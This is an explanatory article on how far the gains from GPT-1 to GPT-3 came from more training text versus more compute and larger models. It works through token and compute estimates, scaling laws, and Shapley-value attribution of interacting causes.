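# How much of the early GPT gains came from more text, and how much from more compute and larger models

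## What grew between GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, programs that predict how a text continues. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, published them in 2018, 2019 and 2020. All three use a type of neural network called the Transformer, and each was much larger than the last and much better at predicting text. GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many adjustable numbers as GPT-1, learned from about 200 times as much text, and took nearly 4,000 times as much arithmetic to train.

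OpenAI increased the training text, compute and model size together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the gains. People who credit mostly the text will expect progress to slow when good text runs short, while those who credit larger models and more compute will expect it to depend on the supply of chips.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

A token is the unit of text a model reads, either a word or part of one. Ordinary web prose has about 1.4 tokens per word and 4.2 bytes per token, based on the corpus sizes reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI gave the sizes of its earlier corpora only in gigabytes, so the bytes-per-token ratio is needed to estimate their token counts.

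A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and "model size" here means the number of parameters (N). During training, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. An epoch is one full pass over the training text.

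Training reduces the model's error, called the loss. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. In the GPT-1 paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues reported a perplexity of 18.4 on the books GPT-1 learned from, or a loss of about 2.9 nats. That number can't be compared with a GPT-2 loss on web pages, because losses are comparable only on the same test text split into tokens in the same way.

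### Where the compute formula comes from

Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A good estimate needs only two quantities.

When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Then comes the backward pass, which works out how the error would change if each parameter changed a little. It needs two sets of derivatives: one for the parameters themselves, and one for the intermediate values that carry the error back from layer to layer. Each set costs about as much as the forward pass did. That adds four operations to the first two, so:

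C ≈ 6 × N × tokens processed

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) calculates that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, based on 6 operations per parameter per token, 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. That is about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the usual unit. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

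The formula leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, which Brown and colleagues say usually takes less than 10% of total compute. Kaplan and colleagues also exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, from N, while the GPT-3 calculation includes them. This choice changes N by less than 1% for GPT-3, but embeddings make up about a quarter of GPT-1's parameters.

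According to the formula, more compute for a given design means a larger model, more tokens processed, or both, so OpenAI could not have increased compute separately.

### Two meanings of "more data"

Distinct tokens are the tokens in the training set, counted once no matter how many times the model trains on them. Tokens processed include every repeat. A model that trains ten times on a corpus of 10 billion distinct tokens processes 100 billion tokens. The compute formula uses only tokens processed.

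For the early GPT models the two numbers went very different ways.

| | GPT-1 (2018) | Largest GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Corpus | BooksCorpus: over 7,000 unpublished books, about 5 GB | WebText: web pages linked from Reddit, 40 GB | Filtered Common Crawl, WebText2, two book collections, English Wikipedia |
| Distinct tokens read | about 1.2 billion (estimate) | about 9.5 billion (estimate) | about 240 billion (estimate), from a stock of about 500 billion |
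| Tokens processed | about 120 billion (estimate) | unpublished; perhaps 90 to 400 billion | 300 billion |
| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | 0.96 | unpublished; perhaps 10 to 40 | 3,640 |
| Context length (tokens the model can take in at once) | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |

From GPT-1 to GPT-3, the number of distinct tokens used in training rose about 200-fold, but the number processed, counting repeated passes over the same text, rose only about 2.5-fold. Nearly all of the growth in compute therefore came from the increase in parameters. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the number of tokens processed may not have risen.

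The token count in the GPT-1 column is an estimate, because Radford and colleagues reported training for 100 epochs but did not say how many tokens they used. OpenAI's post introducing the model put the corpus at about 5 GB. At 4.2 bytes a token, that is 1.2 billion tokens, or 120 billion over 100 epochs, and the formula then gives 0.97 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI calculated 0.96 from the hardware, based on eight graphics processors running for 30 days at a third of their rated speed. Both methods are too rough to expect such close agreement, since the bytes-per-token ratio comes from web pages and a later tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and the one-third utilisation rate is a round number. Still, 120 billion is unlikely to be far off.

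GPT-2's training corpus was slightly over 8 million documents and 40 GB, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). That is about 9.5 billion tokens at the same ratio of bytes to tokens. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said GPT-2 had more than ten times the data of GPT-1, but by the sizes OpenAI gave, it had eight times as much.

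The parameter counts need a small correction too. In the notes to its GPT-2 code, OpenAI admitted that the counts in its paper and earlier posts were wrong. The smallest GPT-2, which the paper listed at 117 million parameters and treated as equivalent to GPT-1, has about 124 million because its vocabulary and context are larger than GPT-1's. Calculating from the layer sizes confirms the 117 million figure for GPT-1. The count for the largest GPT-2 rises from 1.54 billion to about 1.56 billion, which doesn't affect the comparison here.

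OpenAI also changed the architecture and training settings. GPT-2 normalised the signals at a different point in each layer, started training from different initial values and used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, up from about 40,000 in GPT-1. GPT-3 kept most of these changes but made some of its attention layers sparse, so that each token used only part of the context in those layers. The changes were modest, but they mean the models differed in more than size and training text.

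### WebText, WebText2 and OpenWebText

Three corpora with similar names turn up throughout this literature, and it is easy to quote the size of one for another.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma (Reddit's net score of votes), up to December 2017. It used the votes as an easily available sign that a person had found the page worth reading. It removed Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it.

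OpenAI more than doubled WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, by adding links from January to October 2018. Kaplan and colleagues counted 20.3 million documents, 96 GB of text and 22.9 billion tokens in the extended version, WebText2. They used it for their scaling experiments, and it later became part of GPT-3's training text.

OpenAI did not release WebText in full, so outside researchers built a public imitation, OpenWebText, from the same kind of Reddit links. It has about 8 million documents and 9 billion tokens, close to the 9.5 billion tokens estimated for WebText, which gives that estimate some support. Experiments outside OpenAI that are described as using GPT-2's data nearly always use OpenWebText.

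### What GPT-3 read, and how often

GPT-3's corpus was a mixture, and OpenAI deliberately did not sample it in proportion to size. Brown and colleagues gave these figures:

| Part | Times read | Share of training | Size (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |
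| English Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |

Common Crawl is a public archive of scraped web pages, most of them low quality. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of its text and trained a simple classifier to tell raw Common Crawl pages from curated sources such as WebText, Wikipedia and books. It kept mostly the pages that the classifier scored as similar to the curated ones and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 GB. During training, OpenAI sampled the smaller, better sources more often than their size would warrant. Brown and colleagues describe this as accepting a little overfitting (learning the training text too specifically) in return for higher-quality data.

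The WebText2 row is inconsistent. A 22% share of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion, which at 2.9 passes requires a corpus of about 23 billion tokens, but the table lists 19 billion. The 19 billion is probably the error, since 23 billion agrees with the earlier count of WebText2.

From the mixture, we can also calculate how many distinct tokens GPT-3 read, a figure OpenAI did not publish. Training took text from each part without replacement until that part ran out. The model therefore read about 180 billion different tokens from Common Crawl, 24 billion from Books2, and all of the other three parts, for a total of about 240 billion. The remaining 60 billion of the 300 billion tokens processed were repeats, and roughly half of the text OpenAI had prepared went unread.

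### How long GPT-2 trained

The same calculation can't be done for GPT-2, because OpenAI never published how long the model trained. Radford and colleagues gave the batch size (512 sequences) and the context length, but not the number of training steps or epochs. They did report that all four model sizes still underfit WebText, and that the loss on text held back from training was still improving with more training time.

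Later figures for GPT-2's training compute are guesses. They are easy to compare because one epoch takes almost exactly one petaflop/s-day for a model of 1.5 billion parameters and a corpus of 9.5 billion tokens.

The most authoritative estimate of GPT-2's training compute comes from Brown and colleagues, several of whom had built the model, but it is also the vaguest. They put it at "tens of petaflop/s-days", which would mean between 20 and 90 epochs. The phrase appears in a passage about energy use, where precision hardly mattered, and the appendix where they work out the compute of other models has no row for GPT-2.

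Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, estimated that GPT-2 was trained for about 42 epochs, using data from someone else's report on the training run. That report's author had chosen 60 epochs as an equivalent run for their own dataset. Thomas calls the numbers shaky. At 42 epochs, GPT-2 would have processed about 400 billion tokens, more than GPT-3 did.

A lower figure comes from assuming that GPT-2 was trained on a schedule OpenAI used soon afterwards. By default, Kaplan and colleagues trained models for 250,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the same batch size and context length as GPT-2. That is 131 billion tokens, or about 14 passes over WebText. This is a guess, because nothing in their paper shows that GPT-2 was trained for the same number of steps.

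The blogger dynomight collected four estimates of GPT-2's training compute, ranging from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, and settled on a round 10²¹, or about 12 petaflop/s-days. The lowest estimate assumes a single pass over the data, which dynomight notes is wrong for GPT-2. That estimate also implies a corpus of about 21 billion tokens, twice what WebText seems to have held. One of the two highest is for a different model of the same size, and dynomight could not find out how the other was calculated. The remaining estimate, 8 × 10²⁰, comes from an unsupported online claim.

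So 10 to 40 epochs is a fair range for GPT-2, and the upper half better fits the accounts of people who were there. A single pass is very unlikely. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019), which appeared four months after GPT-2 and argued for training on more text just once, said that models were then normally trained for tens to hundreds of epochs. But the fourfold uncertainty in tokens processed makes the compute equally uncertain, and this carries over to any attempt to divide up the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

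### The question, stated exactly

GPT-1 needed further training on labelled examples of each task before it did well. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling tests without such training. GPT-3 cut perplexity on one of those tests, the Penn Treebank, from 35.8 to 20.5, a fall of about 0.56 nats a word. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76%, against 63% for GPT-2, and reached 86% when its input included a few worked examples.

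How much of that fall in loss and rise in test scores would have happened without the added text depends on what stays fixed. One could train the 175-billion-parameter model so that it still processes 300 billion tokens, but draw them all from an older corpus, which would take about 31 passes over WebText or 250 over GPT-1's books. This would isolate the effect of distinct tokens, though the kind of text would change along with the amount. One could instead stop the large model early so that it processes fewer tokens, but that would also reduce compute, so the comparison would test something different. OpenAI published neither run.

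## Why a joint increase has no single correct split

When a model reads its text only once, C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of distinct tokens. Any two of these quantities determine the third, so adding text to a single-pass run also changes the model size, the compute or both.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on one pass through 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Doubling the text could mean keeping the model size and doubling the compute, or keeping the compute and halving the model to 5 billion parameters. If the original run had made two passes through 50 billion tokens, 50 billion new tokens could replace the second pass without changing model size or compute. People call all three changes "more data", but only the last isolates the effect of distinct tokens.

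Halving a model's size to train it on more text with the same compute can easily make it worse. Kaplan and colleagues found that each compute budget has a best model size. At that size, trading a few parameters for a little more text hardly changes the loss, because otherwise a different size would be better. With compute fixed, a lab already training a model of the best size would therefore gain almost nothing from a little more text, while a lab whose model was too large for its budget would benefit from it.

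### The order of the increases

Even when the factors can be changed separately, their joint effect may not split into a separate share for each. Suppose a model's output is N × D, and N and D both start at 1. Doubling both raises the output from 1 to 4, a gain of 3.

If enlarging the model and doubling the text each double output, doing both raises it from 1 to 4 in either order. When the model grows first, it raises output from 1 to 2 and the text raises it from 2 to 4, so the text gets two-thirds of the credit. When the text grows first, it gets one-third and the model gets two-thirds.

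This happens because the two factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Doubling N alone adds 1 and doubling D alone adds 1, but doubling both adds 3. The extra unit appears only when both change, so there is no arithmetic basis for assigning it to either.

The order matters more when the increases are larger. If N and D both rise tenfold, output goes from 1 to 100, and the factor increased first accounts for 9 of the 99 units gained, or about 9%. If both rise a hundredfold, its share is about 1%.

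Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, parameters rose about 1,500-fold and tokens processed about 2.5-fold, which multiplied compute by about 3,750. The extra tokens account for almost none of that rise if they are counted before the extra parameters, but for 60% of it if they are counted after.

### The width of a field

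Psychologists had the same argument about genes and upbringing. *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles* (Tredoux, 2019) quotes a 1958 textbook in which the psychologist Donald Hebb objected to saying that heredity determines 80% of intelligence and environment 20%. He held that both were "of 100 per cent importance" because their effects multiply, and compared the question to asking how much of a field's area comes from its width.

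Tredoux thinks the comparison is a blunder. He argues that a rectangle needs both sides, but two essential things need not be equally important. He also points out that logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the log of the area is the log of the width plus the log of the height, and those two terms can be compared.

Taking logs doesn't settle the split for a single rectangle, because the shares depend on the unit. The shorter side of a 3 by 4 metre rectangle accounts for 44% of the log of the area in metres, but 49% in centimetres. Tredoux also compares the sides directly, 4 being more than 3, but that works only because both are lengths, and parameters and tokens have no common unit.

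Logarithms work better for splitting the change from one rectangle to another, because the units cancel. A field that grows from 1 by 1 to 2 by 8 has doubled once in width and three times in height, so width accounts for a quarter of the growth, whichever side grew first. By this measure, the increase in parameters accounts for about 89% of the growth in compute from GPT-1 to GPT-3. But the split now counts the doublings each side contributed instead of the units of area it added. Logarithms also remove the order problem only for a pure product, and a model's loss is not a pure product.

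Tredoux also replies that we can compare many rectangles. If they all have the same width, differences in height explain all the differences in area. Geneticists reason the same way when they ask why people differ rather than what made one person as tall as he is. Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) had attacked this approach long before.

The geneticist Lewontin argued that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to them. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

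The analysis of variance avoids this problem by splitting each individual's distance from the average into a part for genotype, a part for environment and a leftover for their interaction. Lewontin objected that the result applies only to the population studied, since it depends on which genotypes and environments are common there. Holding the environment constant can even increase the total variation, if the environment is held at a level where genotypes differ more than usual.

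The same thing would happen with language models. Size would explain nearly all the differences in loss among models trained on similar amounts of text, and the amount of text would explain nearly all of them among models of similar size, even if both groups followed exactly the same law.

Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. Nobody can compile one for people, because the same genotype can't grow up in many environments. A similar table is easier to compile for language models, using experiments like those of Kaplan and colleagues, who trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The table would show how much each increase adds when it comes first or second, but it still wouldn't give a single correct split.

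He allowed one exception. If the causes add, so that more text lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size, the composition of the collection doesn't matter. But he warned against assuming this just because the interaction looks small in a narrow range of cases, where interactions tend to be hard to see.

Some philosophers, including Demirtas (2022), still defend the everyday idea that one thing can be more of a cause than another. *Causation comes in degrees* gives the example of two factories polluting the same river. If the waste simply adds up, we can measure each factory's share, so the example seems to me to leave open the harder case, where the effects of the causes don't simply add up.

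### The unit of measurement

Whether two factors add or interact can depend on the scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a widely used scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, E is the part of it that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms are the errors that come from a limited model and limited text. The remaining letters are constants fitted to data. A given increase in text lowers L by the same amount whatever the size of the model, so this is Lewontin's exception, and the split doesn't depend on whether text or model size is increased first. But perplexity is exponential in the loss, which turns the sum into a product, so the effect of more text on perplexity does depend on the size of the model.

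Suppose a model starts with a loss of 4 nats. Enlarging it cuts the loss by 1 nat, and adding text cuts it by another 0.5, for a final loss of 2.5. The table shows the larger model's share of the gain on four scales.

| Scale | Start and end | Model grows first | Text grows first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4 to 2.5 | 67% | 67% |
| Logarithm of the loss | 1.39 to 0.92 | 61% | 72% |
| Perplexity | 54.6 to 12.2 | 81% | 49% |
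| Compute-equivalent gain | 1 to about 12,000 | 3% | 99.9% |

Compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. In Ho and colleagues' terms, an innovation that halves the compute needed to reach some loss has a gain of 2. To convert loss into compute, the table uses a law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05 when compute is allocated well.

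With an exponent that small, a modest cut in loss, from 4 nats to 3, is equivalent to about 315 times the compute. If the model grows first, its growth is equivalent to a 315-fold increase in compute and the added text to a further 38-fold. If the text grows first, the text is equivalent to 14-fold and the model to a further 837-fold. Because these factors multiply, subtracting them gives the extreme shares in the last row. Taking their logarithms gives the model 61% if it grows first and 72% if it grows second, the same shares as the logarithm of the loss.

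I wouldn't treat any of these scales as the true one. Training minimises the loss, while someone paying for chips may care more about the compute multiple. But a percentage means very little unless its scale is stated.

### Necessary, but worth nothing alone

Now suppose the output is the smaller of N and D, and both start at 1. Doubling only the model or only the text leaves the output unchanged, but doubling both doubles it. If we double one and then the other, the second appears to account for the whole gain, even though the gain required both.

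If N instead starts at 1 and D at 5, raising N to 5 multiplies the output by five, while adding text changes nothing. The gain still depends on the text already there, because with only one unit of text the larger model would have gained nothing either. A data overhang would look like this, with a stock of text that goes unused until a larger model can use it. Any account in shares would credit the whole increase to the model, because the amount of text did not change.

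Real models behave less abruptly. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss follows a power law in each factor only when the other factors aren't the bottleneck, and that returns diminish if either model size or text stays fixed while the other grows. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to avoid losing performance. Extra text therefore helps a lot when a model has too little and only slightly when it has plenty, so a small measured effect of adding text doesn't mean the text the model already had was unimportant.

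### Averaging over the orders

If each order of adding the factors gives a different split, one can average the splits. Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule of this kind in 1953 for games in which players earn a payoff together. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects. For language models, the factors are the players and the improvement is the payoff.

In the N × D example, doubling only the model gains 1, doubling only the text gains 1, and doubling both gains 3. The model adds 1 if it is doubled first and 2 if it is doubled second, because the text has then already added 1 of the 3. The model's average over the two orders is 1.5. The text's average is also 1.5, so the two add up to 3.

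For any number of factors n, the share of factor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors other than i, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v is the gain when only the factors in a given set have changed. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. Three factors have 6 orders and 8 combinations, and five have 120 orders and 32 combinations.

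The rule's appeal comes from a theorem. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, state that it is the only way to divide the whole payoff that meets three conditions:

- Symmetry: factors that contribute identically get equal shares.
- Dummy player: a factor that adds nothing to any combination gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

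Ho and colleagues fitted a nonlinear law, so they couldn't calculate each factor's share from the ratios of the law's coefficients. Instead, they used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution to the predicted drop in perplexity, and published the shares for several pairs of models.

The theorem doesn't determine which scale to use, because additivity covers sums of scores but not nonlinear transformations of a score. In the example with the 4-nat model, the larger model's Shapley share is 67% when the gain is measured in loss, 65% in perplexity and 51% in compute-equivalent gain.

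The split also depends on how the factors are listed. Suppose a gain appears only if both a larger model and new text are in place. If they share the credit equally, each gets half. If the amount of text and its quality are counted as separate factors, both necessary, each of the three gets a third. The total share for text rises from a half to two-thirds, although the training hasn't changed.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that using Shapley values to measure importance creates mathematical problems, and that fixing them adds complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which an irrelevant feature gets some of the credit and a relevant one gets none.

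Both papers are about explaining a single prediction of a trained model by dividing it among the model's inputs, so their results don't automatically apply to dividing the gain between two fixed endpoints among the factors that changed. In that setting, a factor that makes no difference in any combination does get zero, but one that matters can get zero too. Suppose a larger model trained on the old text overfits and scores 1 point worse, more text alone adds 1 point, and both together add 2. The larger model contributes −1 when it is added first and +1 when it is added second, so its Shapley share is zero, even though it changed the score both times.

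The more basic objection is that the average doesn't match the effect of any change anyone could make. In the N × D example, enlarging the model alone gains 1, and keeping it small while doubling the text loses 2 compared with doubling both. Neither equals the Shapley share of 1.5, so using that share to predict the effect of a cut would give the wrong answer.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it is bookkeeping. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) argues that explaining a change between two fixed points requires considering every order in which the features could have changed, which the Shapley value does. The shares add up to the total, and nobody can tilt them by choosing a convenient order. I think that reply justifies the shares as bookkeeping. Accountants divide the rent of a shared building by an agreed rule without claiming that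 the rent would fall by exactly a department's share if that department moved out. Readers can compare Shapley shares across two studies that use the same factors and scale, but can't use them to predict what happens when someone runs out of text.

### Two questions that do have answers

One way to measure the text's contribution is to change only the text and record the gain. Another is to change everything else, keep the text fixed, and see how much of the joint gain is lost. With two factors, these are the gains from adding the text first and adding it last, and the Shapley value is their average. Both comparisons use models that someone could train.

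The shares credited to each factor needn't add up to 100%. In the N × D example, doubling only the model gains 1 and doubling only the text gains 1, for a total of 2, which is less than the actual gain of 3. Holding the model fixed loses 2 and holding the text fixed loses 2, for a total of 4, which is more than the actual gain. When the factors partly replace each other, as in the perplexity example, the gains from single changes add up to more than the joint gain, and the losses add up to less.

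Answering both questions also requires specifying what else stays the same, such as whether the large model repeats the old text or stops early. With those conditions fixed, separating the two factors takes four training runs: the old model on the old text, the new model on the new text, and the two mixed pairs. Developers usually release only the matched pairs, so results for the mixed pairs have to be estimated from a fitted scaling law or taken from someone else's experiment.

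## Comparisons among the released GPT models

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and GPT-3 in eight, and several of those sizes nearly match. The two families therefore include some combinations of model size and training text that the three famous models lack, such as a small model trained on the newer text. But OpenAI also changed other things between the families, so comparing models of similar size doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

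### Four sizes of GPT-2 on the same text

Radford and colleagues trained all four GPT-2 models on WebText and tested them zero-shot, with no further training on the test tasks. The table uses the parameter counts in their paper, which are slightly too low. It covers LAMBADA, the last-word test; the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of English text; and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

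| Parameters | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Penn Treebank perplexity | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 35.1 | 46.0% | 65.9 | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 15.6 | 55.5% | 47.3 | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 10.9 | 60.1% | 40.3 | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million | 8.6 | 63.2% | 35.8 | 17.5 |

The largest model has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Its loss was 1.40 nats lower on LAMBADA and 0.61 nats lower on the Penn Treebank. Each doubling in size helped less than the one before. On the Penn Treebank, a doubling reduced the loss by about 0.21 nats between the two smallest models, 0.14 between the middle two, and 0.12 between the two largest.

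Other tests mostly showed the same pattern. The largest model answered 4.1% of the factual questions in Natural Questions, while the smallest did no better than the 1.0% from always giving the most common answer for each question type. The largest also scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a reading-comprehension test scored by word overlap with a reference answer (F1). Radford and colleagues give the smaller models' results on these two tests only as curves. They describe the gains across tasks as log-linear in size, meaning that multiplying the size by a given factor adds a similar number of points each time. Scores for picking a missing common noun in a children's book did not rise between the 762-million-parameter model (93.5%) and the largest (93.3%), probably because little room for improvement was left.

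The four GPT-2 models were trained on the same corpus, so differences in text can't explain any of the differences in their performance. But compute increased along with size. A larger model does more arithmetic on every token, so if all four models processed the same number of tokens, the largest used 13 times as much compute as the smallest. The equal token count is an assumption, because Radford and colleagues didn't publish the number of training steps. To compare sizes at equal compute, OpenAI would have had to train the smallest model on 13 times as many tokens. That would have improved it, since Radford and colleagues found that the loss on held-out text was still falling with more training, but no published run shows how much of the gap it would have closed.

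### Why underfitting matters here

Even the largest GPT-2 model underfit WebText, meaning that it was too small, or had trained too briefly, to capture the patterns in its training text. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 performed similarly on WebText's training pages and on pages held back from training, and that performance on both improved as the models grew. An overfitting model would have done much better on the training pages.

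More text of the same kind could have lowered GPT-2's loss on held-out pages by at most about the gap between that loss and its training loss, which was small. If OpenAI had replaced the repeated passes with fresh pages from the same source, keeping the model's size and the number of tokens processed the same, the training loss would have stayed the same or risen a little, because fresh pages are at least as hard to predict as pages the model has already seen. The held-out loss would have fallen to about that level and no further.

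The argument is a rule of thumb and applies only to models of GPT-2's size. A model with 100 times as many parameters could memorise much more of a 40 GB corpus, and the gap would probably widen. The argument also doesn't apply to text of a different kind. Adding books or encyclopedia articles might teach a model things that no amount of text linked from Reddit would.

### Eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens

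Brown and colleagues trained eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens each, and they describe a single mixture of text for all of them. The compute figures below come from the formula, and the scores are zero-shot. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions that the model answers from memory.

| Parameters | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | LAMBADA | Winograd | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.6 | 42.7% | 66.3% | 4% |
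| 350 million | 7.3 | 54.3% | 72.9% | 8% |
| 760 million | 16 | 60.4% | 74.7% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 27 | 63.6% | 76.9% | 20% |
| 2.7 billion | 56 | 67.1% | 82.4% | 31% |
| 6.7 billion | 140 | 70.3% | 85.7% | 39% |
| 13 billion | 270 | 72.5% | 87.9% | 42% |
| 175 billion | 3,640 | 76.2% | 88.3% | 64% |

Size and compute both increase 1,400-fold down the table, while the training text stays the same. The smallest model answered 4% of the trivia questions correctly, even though it was trained on the same information as the largest. The new corpus may have contributed to GPT-3's success, but it couldn't produce that success in a small model.

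How much the extra size helped depends heavily on the test, and also on whether the input includes worked examples. Winograd scores had almost levelled off by 13 billion parameters, but the TriviaQA score rose by 22 points between the 13-billion and 175-billion models. Brown and colleagues also found a sharp jump in arithmetic between those two models. Without worked examples, the LAMBADA score rose by 33.5 points from the smallest model to the largest. With examples it rose by 64 points, because they lowered the smallest model's score to 22% and raised the largest model's to 86.4%.

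Loss changed more regularly. Brown and colleagues added six tiny models, with as few as 100,000 parameters, and found that loss followed a power law in compute across the whole range, with at most a slight departure at the highest compute levels.

Comparing the GPT-3 models still doesn't separate the effect of size from that of compute, because OpenAI didn't train any smaller model for long enough to match the largest one's compute. OpenAI also used larger batches for the larger models, so the 175-billion-parameter model received about 94,000 parameter updates and the smallest about 600,000.

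The released models also do not show how much text the largest one needed. Brown and colleagues found that the gap between the loss on training text and on held-out text barely grew with model size or training time, and they attributed most of the gap to the held-out text being harder. GPT-3 therefore had enough text to avoid serious overfitting, but nobody trained a 175-billion-parameter model on half or a tenth as much to see how little would be enough.

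### GPT-2 and GPT-3 at nearly the same size

Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 models can hold size roughly constant while changing the training text. GPT-3's 1.3-billion-parameter model is close in size to the largest GPT-2 model, and the three smaller sizes in each family match almost exactly. Both families use the same tokenizer, so they split test text into the same tokens.

The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 63.6% on LAMBADA, and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 63.2%. These scores probably aren't comparable, so the small gap is weak evidence that the new text didn't help. Many of GPT-2's wrong answers were sensible next words that couldn't end the sentence, so Radford and colleagues added a stop-word filter, which bars the model from answering with common words such as "the". The filter raised the largest GPT-2 model's score from 52.7% to 63.2%, the figure OpenAI gave when it announced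 GPT-2.

Brown and colleagues describe the filter as an earlier workaround and don't report using one for GPT-3. Perplexity, which the filter doesn't affect, also suggests that they didn't use one. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, has published the perplexities of the smaller GPT-3 models alongside their accuracies. The table converts these perplexities to losses.

| Size | GPT-2 loss on LAMBADA | GPT-3 loss on LAMBADA | Difference | GPT-2 accuracy, filtered | GPT-3 accuracy |
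|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 120 million | 3.56 | 2.92 | 0.64 | 46.0% | 42.7% |
| About 350 million | 2.75 | 2.21 | 0.54 | 55.5% | 54.3% |
| About 760 million | 2.39 | 1.88 | 0.51 | 60.1% | 60.4% |

At every size, GPT-3 gave the right word much more probability than GPT-2 did, yet its accuracy was about the same or lower. The 760-million-parameter GPT-3 had a loss of 1.88, against 2.16 for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The accuracy results would be odd if both models were scored by the same procedure, but a filter applied only to GPT-2 would easily explain them.

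Running every model through the same test program would settle the matter, but OpenAI never released the smaller GPT-3 models. It sold access to models without disclosing their sizes. EleutherAI guessed the sizes by running these models through its own harness, a program that tests and scores every model the same way, and comparing the results with Brown and colleagues' figures.

One of the models, Ada, scored close to the 350-million-parameter GPT-3. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the best ending for a story, Ada scored 43.4% and GPT-3 scored 43.6%. The gap was wider on LAMBADA, at 51.6% against 54.3%. Ada's LAMBADA perplexity was 9.95 against 9.09, a difference of 0.09 nats in loss. If Ada is that model, switching test programs changes the loss far less than the half a nat that separates the families. However, EleutherAI warned that OpenAI was probably still adjusting its commercial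 models.

### What else changed between the families

Differences in training length complicate the comparison most. Each GPT-3 model processed 300 billion tokens, while GPT-2 probably processed between 90 and 400 billion. If GPT-2's total was near 90 billion, GPT-3's advantage at equal size comes partly from three times as much compute, but if it was near 400 billion, GPT-3 performed better with less compute.

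Most of the other changes look less important for LAMBADA. GPT-3 has twice GPT-2's context length, but a LAMBADA passage is a paragraph long and fits in either. GPT-3's sparse attention layers attend to only part of the context, so they are unlikely to improve predictions. The larger GPT-3 models are wider and have fewer layers than GPT-2 models of the same size, but the two smallest pairs have the same width and number of layers, and their gaps are at least as large as those of the larger pairs.

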